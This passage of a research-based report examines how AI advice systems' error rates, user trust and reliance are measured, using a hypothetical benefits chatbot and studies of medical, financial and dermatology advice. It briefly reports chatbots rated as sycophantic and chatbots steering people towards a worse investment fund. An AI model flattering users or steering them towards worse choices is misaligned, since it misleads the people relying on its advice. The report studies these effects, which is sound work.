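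A planted set therefore bounds the error rate only for questions like those in the set. If the chatbot makes no mistakes on 300 planted questions, its true error rate on such questions is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. That bound applies to users' questions only if the planted ones resemble a random sample of them. Suppose 2% of users' questions contain a false premise and the chatbot fails 30% of planted questions of this kind. At that rate, false-premise questions add 0.6 percentage points to its overall error rate. The test doesn't measure errors on the other 98% of users' questions, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98.6%.

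If the builder publishes the planted questions, later models' training data may include them and their answers. The error rate could then drop because the models have memorized the answers rather than because their advice has improved.

### Non-experts with documents

People without training in a field can check an answer if they have the right document and enough time. In the public-services test described earlier, volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged 93%, well above the best model.

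People do worse when they have less time. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people answers about the internal affairs of fictional companies, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers had planted errors in 63 of the 100 answers. Participants could open the source documents and had five minutes to answer three multiple-choice questions about each case.

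| What participants saw | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| Contradicted and unsupported sentences in different colours | 87.5% |
| The same colours, with explanations | 86.9% |

Even with the documents available, people who saw no highlighting got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Highlighting clearly helped. Adding explanations brought no measurable further gain, although participants tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful.

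The highlighting came from GPT-5, which classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. GPT-5 had also generated the text, and the errors were deliberate, so real errors may be harder to find. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers deliberately reversed the labels, and accuracy was lower. A benefits office that gave its staff a detector with many false alarms might not see the same improvement. The quiz also tested whether people could find facts in a document, which is easier than deciding whether a rule applies to a particular claimant.

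AI-assisted debate is meant to help with that kind of judgement. Two models argue for different answers, and a person who could not have answered alone decides which case is stronger. Gorbett and colleagues point out that debate, like other schemes in which models check each other, depends on the check staying informative when a model is wrong. For example, if neither model finds the page with the Scottish time limit, the person judging will not hear about it.

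### What happens to the people who ask

An outcome test measures what people do after using a system. In the benefits example, it might count how many claimants then apply for the right benefit. The result reflects errors that checking the text would not reveal, such as a user misreading a correct answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a test with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

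The test still needed experts, but only once per scenario. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers could then score 2,400 responses without a doctor reading each one.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds, and the two groups chose the right course about equally often.

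The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from incomplete messages. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

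Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The model mentioned at least one in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so their selections were only slightly better than the models' full set of suggestions.

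An outcome test therefore measures the user and the conversation as well as the answers, and a builder can't convert its result into a hallucination rate. It also needs a control group. Participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time overall, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five options, and without a control group readers might have attributed that difference to the chatbots.

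Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

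The participants read about invented symptoms, and real illness might make people more careful or more anxious. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenario, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

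## How user trust and reliance are measured

The benefits chatbot's trust score of 4.2 could come from a single question at the end of each chat, such as "How much do you trust this assistant?", with options from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). Suppose 100 users reply: 45 choose 5, 35 choose 4, 15 choose 3 and 5 choose 2. The mean is (225 + 140 + 45 + 10) / 100 = 4.2. But the mean would also be 4.2 if 80 users chose 5 and 20 chose 1. If the builder published only the mean, readers would not know that in the second case a fifth of users did not trust the chatbot at all, perhaps because they had all asked about one benefit that it handles badly.

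The mean also has sampling error. If 45 people reply, with opinions spread as in the first example, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.25, so a rise from 4.2 to 4.3 after an update could easily be chance. People who give up halfway through a chat never reach the question, which probably raises the score.

Some widely quoted trust figures don't refer to a specific system. Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports research by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, on 18- to 40-year-olds who own investments or are considering them. The research found that 56% trust AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio and 29% for social media influencers. The 56% is the share of people who trust AI tools and doesn't show how much they trust them. Each person may also have had a different tool in mind.

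Trust scores can also depend on whether respondents have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice thought AI advice was as valid as human advice, while people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. A paid tester might therefore give the benefits chatbot a higher score than a claimant whose rent depends on the answer.

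### Questionnaires with several items

If a survey asks only one question about trust, each respondent decides what "trust" means. One claimant may be thinking of accuracy and another of what happens to her personal details. Researchers usually ask respondents to rate several statements instead, called items, and average the ratings.

The best-known questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They had people rate how closely various words related to trust and distrust, grouped the words statistically and wrote 12 items from the groups. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system".

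To get one score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 ratings. A claimant who gives 2 to every distrust item and 5 to every other item scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12 = 5.4.

Some items in trust questionnaires don't suit chatbots. The item "I am familiar with the system" measures experience, so the trust score can rise just because people have used the chatbot more often.

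*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) offers a shorter trust scale for AI, with eight items and five levels of agreement. One item comes close to a question about accuracy: respondents rate whether they feel they will get the right answers when they rely on the tool. On another, they rate whether the tool works quickly. If faster replies raised every user's speed rating from 3 to 5 and the other ratings stayed the same, the average over the eight items would rise by 0.25, even though the tool's answers had not changed.

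Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested both scales in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. They showed 1,485 people interactions with a self-driving car or a chatbot, some designed to look trustworthy and others untrustworthy. The results supported Hoffman and colleagues' scale but suggested that the older scale needs changes.

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. They tested it on 1,000 people in the United States and dropped two redundant items, leaving six. The items formed two groups, which the researchers interpreted as closeness to language models and reliance on them. This grouping fitted the answers from a separate part of the sample very well, with a comparative fit index of 0.995 out of a maximum of 1.

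That result supports the way the researchers grouped the items, but it doesn't show that people who score higher use more accurate models. A user could score high on closeness because she enjoys talking to the model, whatever she thinks of its accuracy.

### Habitual agreement and mixed feelings

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises their trust score if every item expresses trust. If a claimant rates every statement one point higher than she really feels, her score on such a scale rises by a full point. On Jian and colleagues' scale, agreeing with seven of the items raises the score and agreeing with the other five lowers it, so her score rises by only (7 − 5) / 12 ≈ 0.17 points.

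Including distrust items is a useful protection, but their order may matter. Jian and colleagues put all five distrust items first. In *Positive Bias in the "Trust in Automated Systems Survey"?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) raised the concern that this order biases people towards answers that express trust.

Another criticism is that reversing the distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8 assumes that distrust is simply the opposite of trust. A claimant who has hardly used the chatbot and gives 4 to every item scores 4.0. A second claimant has had good answers about child benefit but knows that the chatbot gets housing rules wrong. She gives 6 to all seven positive items and all five distrust items, and scores (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. The two scores are almost the same, although the second claimant has strong views and good reason to check some answers but not others.

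Scharowski and colleagues found evidence that trust and distrust are separate and can exist together. The evidence is not conclusive, because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones. People who misread negative statements, or who agree with everything, can make those items appear to measure a separate attitude. Even so, the builder loses nothing by reporting two averages. The second claimant's would be 6 for trust and 6 for distrust, which is much more informative than the combined average of 4.3.

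### What a reliability of 0.93 means

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. The most common reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely people's answers to the different items go together. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, and with each item given equal weight after standardising,

α = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*).

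Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.93 for a four-item trust scale adapted from Jian and colleagues' scale and a short version that McGrath and colleagues published in 2025. An alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.77 on a four-item scale but only about 0.53 on a 12-item one, so a longer questionnaire can reach the same alpha with less consistent answers.

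An alpha of 0.93 is high, which means the differences between people's scores were not mostly noise from individual items. But alpha can also be high for unwanted reasons. If all the items are worded positively, people who habitually agree will rate every one highly, which raises both alpha and the score. Asking nearly the same question four times also raises alpha.

The design of the experiment shows why a high alpha is not evidence of accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. They made three of the answers right and three wrong for every participant. The chatbot was therefore 50% accurate for everyone, so differences in its accuracy can't have caused the consistent differences in people's trust scores. Yazan and colleagues also did not intend the scale to measure the accuracy of those answers, since its items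 concerned trust in chatbots for finding information in general.

A valid measure of trust should at least respond when researchers change something that ought to affect trust, which is why Scharowski and colleagues compared trustworthy with untrustworthy systems. A builder who wants to use the score as evidence of accuracy must also show that it rises and falls with the share of answers that experts mark right. Alpha can't be used to show this, because researchers calculate it only from the questionnaire responses.

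### What users do with the advice

Measures of behaviour don't depend on what people mean by trust. One such measure is whether users check an answer. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they opened, because some earlier researchers had relied on participants' own reports of whether they had looked anything up. Yazan's team also recorded agreement, meaning how often a participant's final answer matched the chatbot's.

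Agreement overstates reliance, because a participant who would have chosen the same answer alone still counts as agreeing. To separate the two, researchers can ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask again. The share of answers switched is

switch share = (times the user changed to the system's answer) / (times the user's first answer differed from it).

For amounts, researchers use the weight of advice:

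weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a claimant expects a weekly payment of £60, the chatbot's estimate is £90, and she settles on £80. The weight of advice is 20 / 30 = 0.67. It would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had accepted its figure. Researchers must leave out cases where the first answer already equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

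An average weight of 0.43 could mean that everyone moved 43% of the way towards the advice, or that 43% of people accepted it completely and the rest ignored it. The weight also does not depend on whether the advice was right. If the claimant's correct payment was £60, the 0.67 measures how far the chatbot misled her.

### The two rates of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance using only the cases where following the advice determines whether the user's answer is right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that users adopt when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that users reject when their first answer was correct.

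The invented counts below come from 200 yes-or-no questions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

| User's first answer | Chatbot's advice | Cases | Final answer follows the chatbot | User keeps a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The user and the chatbot disagreed in 100 cases, and the user switched in 49 + 18 = 67 of them, so the switch share is 67%. The two reliance rates are

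relative AI reliance = 49 / 70 = 70%

relative self-reliance = 12 / 30 = 40%.

When the chatbot contradicted them, users followed 70% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, so they could only slightly tell the two apart. This ability can be scored by adding the rate of following right advice to the rate of rejecting wrong advice and subtracting 1, which here gives 0.70 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.10. The score works like Youden's *J* for graders. It is 1 for a user who always makes the right choice, and 0 for one who always follows the chatbot, never follows it or decides by tossing a coin.

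These users would look much better on the usual measure, final accuracy. They began with 120 right answers out of 200 (60%) and ended with 90 + 49 + 12 = 151 (75.5%). But if they had switched to the chatbot's answer in a random 67% of disagreements, they would have reached about 73.4%. So 13.4 of the 15.5 points they gained came from following a chatbot that was usually right, and only about 2 came from choosing when to follow it. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right on 80% of the questions.

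The rates are hard to measure for a good system because wrong advice is rare. If the chatbot is wrong on 3% of questions, and users would have answered 60% of those correctly on their own, 1,000 questions provide only 18 cases for calculating self-reliance. Researchers often add errors deliberately to get more cases, as Yazan and colleagues did. Participants then see a much worse system than people normally use, and may become more suspicious than they would be outside the study.

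Asking for a first answer can also change behaviour. A claimant who has already answered "yes" may defend that answer, whereas most people with a benefits question ask because they have no answer.

### When trust and behaviour diverge

The largest gap between attitude and behaviour in recent work comes from investment experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab. Participants, who could win or lose real money, first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then studied the investments and decided how much to put in. Finally, each received a recommendation from a randomly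 assigned human or AI and could change the amount.

Musso and Kappes found in all three experiments that AI advice influenced people's decisions about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, they examined trust separately and found that people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less likely to act on the AI's recommendation.

An earlier conference poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), gives more detail on two experiments of this kind. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the other, 578 people played 26 rounds. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so someone who planned to invest £40 and was advised to invest £80 would invest about £57 if she moved by the average amount.

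The average preference was also mild. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), participants averaged 56.78, close to indifference at 50. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the adviser they preferred. A later abstract, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024), covers 716 people, the total of those two experiments, and suggests that preference and use of advice are independent. That is too strong, given the exception for people with strong preferences. A safer conclusion is that the researchers could predict little about what people would do from a mild preference.

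Musso and Kappes think that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful. This would explain why low trust in AI as a whole had no effect on a decision about one investment. The poster offers some support, since people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. Someone building a benefits advice system who wants to predict reliance should therefore ask users "Will you act on this answer?" rather than "Do you trust AI?"

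Unreliable measures can also hide a real correlation between trust and reliance. If the true correlation is 0.6, and the measures of trust and reliance have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the expected correlation in the data is only 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.27. A single experiment with few participants could miss a correlation that small. But noise less convincingly explains why human and AI advice had similar effects in all three experiments.

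Other studies disagree on how people react to advice from an algorithm. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts writes that most studies find people averse to algorithms, while others find the opposite. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites earlier research that may explain the disagreement. In that research, the way experimenters described the human and the algorithm affected how competent each seemed, and so whose advice people took.

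Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so their results can't show whether distrustful people were right to follow them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect, so there was a right answer. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points.

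The chatbot clearly influenced people in both directions. The larger drop doesn't prove that people found the bad advice more persuasive, because if most people would have picked the better fund anyway, the share had more room to fall than to rise. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, which one might expect to make people more careful. The abstract gives no trust ratings, so this is evidence only about reliance.

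People can also rate one adviser as more trustworthy than another without making different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donation decisions still did not differ between the three groups.

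A builder who saw only the ratings would have expected the chatbots to affect donations more. The chatbots may have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the averages unchanged. Calculating weight of advice for each person would reveal this, but only if participants had stated an amount before the conversation.

### When they agree

Trust and behaviour match better when people rate advice they have just received. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, although being satisfied with advice is not quite the same as trusting it.

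PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes another investment study, by Hermann and Alberhasky. In its final experiment, 376 people considered a safe bond fund and a risky emerging-markets fund. They were more likely to listen to a romantic partner, or to a partner who had used AI, than to an AI alone. Affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cared about their financial wellbeing, was the strongest predictor of whether they would listen.

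This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the partner's advice came in a written scenario. People who report warm feelings in a survey may also say in the same survey that they would follow the advice. If people rely on an adviser because it seems to care, a trust score could predict reliance very well without measuring how many answers were right.

Yazan and colleagues compared participants' trust with their recorded behaviour and found that existing attitudes, including trust in chatbots, were the main influence on whether participants checked an answer. Some checked regardless of the question, and others accepted the chatbot's answers by default. The researchers call the trust they measured "prior trust", but they asked about it after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in an error might have reported less trust, so the relationship may partly reflect the effect of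 checking on trust.

If the experiment's result holds for benefits advice, the builder could still use trust scores to estimate how many claimants will act on an answer without opening the linked page. The builder could not tell from the scores whether claimants check the answers that need checking, because in the experiment, whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the answer.

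## The case that user trust reflects accuracy

Users of an advice system know some things that its builder does not. A claimant who followed a benefits chatbot's advice knows whether the office accepted her form, and one who opened the linked page knows whether it matched the answer. People who think trust scores carry information about accuracy start from this knowledge. They need to claim only that trust tends to be higher where answers are better, not that every user judges well. One rating may mostly reflect the user's mood, but moods largely cancel out over several thousand ratings, while the system's accuracy affects every user. Screen design also affects every user, though, so averaging can't separate its effect from that of accuracy.

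### Performance and trust in automation

The main support for this view comes from research on people working with machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes three bases of trust: performance (how well the machine achieves the user's goals), process (whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (whether it seems designed to serve the user's interests). Performance is the closest to accuracy.

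*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a robot sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was never used in the field because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly and soldiers did not trust it. The researchers also pooled earlier studies of what influences trust in robots, some of which reported correlations while others compared groups. For the group comparisons, the effect size *d* is the difference between the groups' average trust, divided by the standard deviation.

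| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average *d* in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's other attributes, such as a human-like appearance | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |
| Task and surroundings | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |

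Performance had the largest effect on both measures. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.71 means the average person with the better robot trusted it more than about 76% of people with the worse robot trusted theirs. A correlation of 0.34 is more modest, with performance accounting for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34² = 0.12).

The 0.71 comes from only two experiments. Results from the five correlational studies also varied far more than chance would explain, so the 0.34 may not hold in any particular setting. Hancock and colleagues excluded studies of decision aids, which are closer to advice systems than robots are. A claimant who is given the wrong savings limit can't see the error in the way a soldier can see a robot lurch.

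A later meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 articles and includes chatbots. It also found that reliability predicts trust, but so do users' characteristics and some features that don't affect performance. Human-like design was another significant predictor.

People also lower their trust when they see errors. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes a simulated factory where people received feedback on a system that identified faulty items. Their trust settled at a level correlated with the system's accuracy, and failures affected trust more than successes did. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) notes that trust falls especially fast after errors on tasks that people consider easy. A claimant might therefore stop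 trusting a chatbot that adds up her income wrongly but keep trusting one that misstates an eligibility rule, even though the second error could cost her much more.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments to separate the accuracy people are told a model has from the accuracy they see. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 of the 40 cases, a screen showed how many predictions they and the model had got right. At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model before and after seeing that screen.

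In the first experiment, the researchers told each of 1,994 people that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, and 80% of those in the first half were right. The stated accuracy explained 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings for the first half and 0.8% for the second. People gave less weight to the stated accuracy once they had seen results.

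In the third experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,042 people to see the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. Everyone then saw identical predictions for the last 20. People who had seen the model do better reported more trust in it and switched to its answers more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that seeing a model perform better increases trust in it, and that trust ratings can reflect this increase.

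However, participants learned the model's accuracy from the feedback screen, and most advice systems don't have one. In the first experiment, before they saw that screen, participants trusted identical predictions more when the advertised accuracy was higher. A builder that advertises "97% accurate" might therefore get a better trust score without improving any answers.

People also seemed to judge the model against themselves. In the first experiment, every group followed the model more often after the feedback, even when they had been told to expect 95% accuracy and had seen 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model. Yin and colleagues considered three explanations, and the data best fitted the one that people trust a model more when they see that it is more accurate than they are. If this holds for benefits advice, claimants who know very little about the rules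 might give a mediocre chatbot a high trust score.

### How people infer accuracy from cues

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of both the successes and the failures. It starts from psychological models of how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Users likewise can't observe a system's accuracy, so they infer it from cues such as its speed, its explanations, a company logo or a colleague's opinion.

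On this account, an accurate judgement depends on four conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The cue is relevant to trustworthiness | A well-known brand may have an inaccurate chatbot |
| The cue is available | Users have no access to information about the training data |
| The user detects it | The date of a benefits page is behind a link that the claimant doesn't open |
| The user interprets it correctly | She sees the date but doesn't know that the rules have changed since |

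Simple arithmetic shows how much information can be lost along the way. If one cue is the only link between accuracy and trust, and the relationships are linear, then

correlation of trust with accuracy = (correlation of cue with accuracy) × (correlation of trust with cue).

If a cue correlates with accuracy at 0.7 and trust correlates with the cue at 0.5, trust and accuracy correlate at only 0.35. An official-looking crest might correlate with trust at 0.9, but if it is unrelated to accuracy, it contributes nothing to that correlation. A cue that closely tracks accuracy also contributes nothing if nobody notices it. A trust score is therefore informative about accuracy only if the cues behind it are valid, visible and used.

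Even with good cues, two people can reasonably differ in how much they trust a system. In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a novice accepts a system that is 85% accurate because she would do worse alone, while an expert requires 95%. In another, a system detects melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin but 80% on dark skin, so patients with the same standards should trust it to different degrees. Similarly, a benefits chatbot might deserve high trust from claimants in England and low trust from claimants in Scotland, a difference that an average score would hide.

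People also learn from each other's judgements. If a welfare adviser checks the chatbot's answers for a month and then recommends it, her clients' trust may reflect her knowledge even though they couldn't have checked the answers themselves. But a recommendation from someone who liked the chatbot without checking its answers would raise their trust too. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022), who also treat trust as a response to cues, ask how to protect users from systems designed to win trust deceptively. Users can't tell good systems from bad ones by a cue that a builder can easily add to any system, such as a friendly name.

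### Physicians with evidence to check

The best evidence that users are informed comes from a dermatology experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a retrieval system called CORA. It searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

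Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported that answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, and could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that reputation would not affect the ratings, and highlighted relevant sentences so that the physicians would not overlook them. They never told the physicians which answers were right.

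The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The study had no comparison group of physicians who simply reconsidered their answers or consulted a textbook, so some of the gain may not be due to CORA.

Their ratings of the citations also separated right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of the three found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. The percentages imply these counts:

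| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citation judged supportive | 143 | 11 |
| No citation judged supportive | 25 | 13 |

Treating the lack of a supportive citation as a warning sign would have flagged 13 of the 24 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 54%. It would not have flagged 143 of the 168 right ones, a specificity of 85%. For a yes-or-no signal like this, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or about 70%. The physicians' ratings therefore contained information about accuracy, even though nobody had told the physicians the correct answers.

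That result supports the view that informed users can recognise better answers, but the physicians rated citation support, not trust. Ratings of their trust in CORA might have separated right answers from wrong ones better or worse than these ratings did. The physicians also rated the passages after answering the question themselves and seeing CORA's answer. Despite the instructions, some may have been more generous to a passage when they agreed with the answer. If so, part of the gap between 92.9% and 65.8% reflects their medical knowledge, which a claimant reading a benefits page would not have. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA classed the material it found as sufficient, and real users would also ask others.

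### When wrong advice seems supported

The same experiment provides a strong objection to the view that informed users' trust reflects accuracy. Chanda and colleagues calculated the two rates of appropriate reliance separately for advice with a citation the physician had judged supportive and for advice without one.

| Physician's rating | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
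|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when wrong advice had citations that seemed to support it, but in only 2 of 25 cases when it did not. Citations that seemed supportive also helped physicians accept good advice.

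When physicians judged that a citation supported the advice, they followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice. Their score for telling the two apart was 0.12 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.29 across all cases. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

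The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 17% to 53% for the 34.8% and from 79% to 100% for the 92.0%. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also didn't choose which answers would seem supported. Physicians may have felt least sure of their own answers on the questions that had a convincing wrong answer, and they might have accepted that answer even without a citation. To settle this, researchers would have to attach supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages to both right and wrong answers.

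Physicians were right to treat an apparent lack of support as a warning, but they gave it too much weight. In the 75 cases where no citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 50. Physicians accepted its answer in only 17 of those 50, so they missed 33 chances to correct their own errors. Keeping their own answers helped them avoid 23 errors. The counts for the 192 questions put CORA's own accuracy at 87.5%, above the 82.6% that physicians reached with its help.

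### Whose ratings could be informative

Most people who use advice systems know less than these physicians and look at less of the evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. The citations were either search results relevant to the answer or random links from other people's questions.

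Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five raised it no more than one did. But random citations raised it less than relevant ones, so trust did depend somewhat on citation quality. Participants used the mouse to check citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). They tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted.

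For most answers, then, users knew a citation was there but had not examined it. If a benefits chatbot adds a link to every answer, the presence of a link can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The builder could get more informative ratings by asking welfare advisers instead of claimants, and by asking "Does the linked page support this answer for this claimant?" instead of "Do you trust this assistant?" The raters would have to open the page before answering. Even then, their ratings could miss many errors, since physicians with the passages in front of them still found support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers.

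Raters' standards would also vary. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that people assessing a medical agent built on a language model differed in the benchmarks they used and in how they looked for and interpreted cues. A builder could reduce that variation by giving raters a common standard, such as whether the page states every condition that applies.

Claimants who can't judge an answer can sometimes judge its results, so the builder could ask for ratings after the benefits office has made its decision. Those ratings would still miss people whom the chatbot wrongly discouraged from applying, but claimants would have had time to notice other mistakes.

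How well this works depends on how many errors users notice. Suppose each claimant asks three questions, and anyone who notices an error rates the chatbot two points lower. If the error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the share of claimants who receive at least one wrong answer rises from 8.7% to 16.9%. If claimants notice every error, the average score falls by about 0.16 points. If ratings vary as much as in the earlier example that averaged 4.2, the builder would need about 220 ratings before the change and another 220 after it for a fall that large to exceed the 95% margin of error. If claimants notice only one error in five, the score falls by about 0.035 points, and the builder would need about 4,700 ratings each time.

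## The case that user trust reflects presentation and the user

The opposing view is that trust scores mostly reflect how a system presents its answers and who is rating them. If claimants notice few of a benefits chatbot's errors, something other than those errors must explain most of the differences between their ratings.

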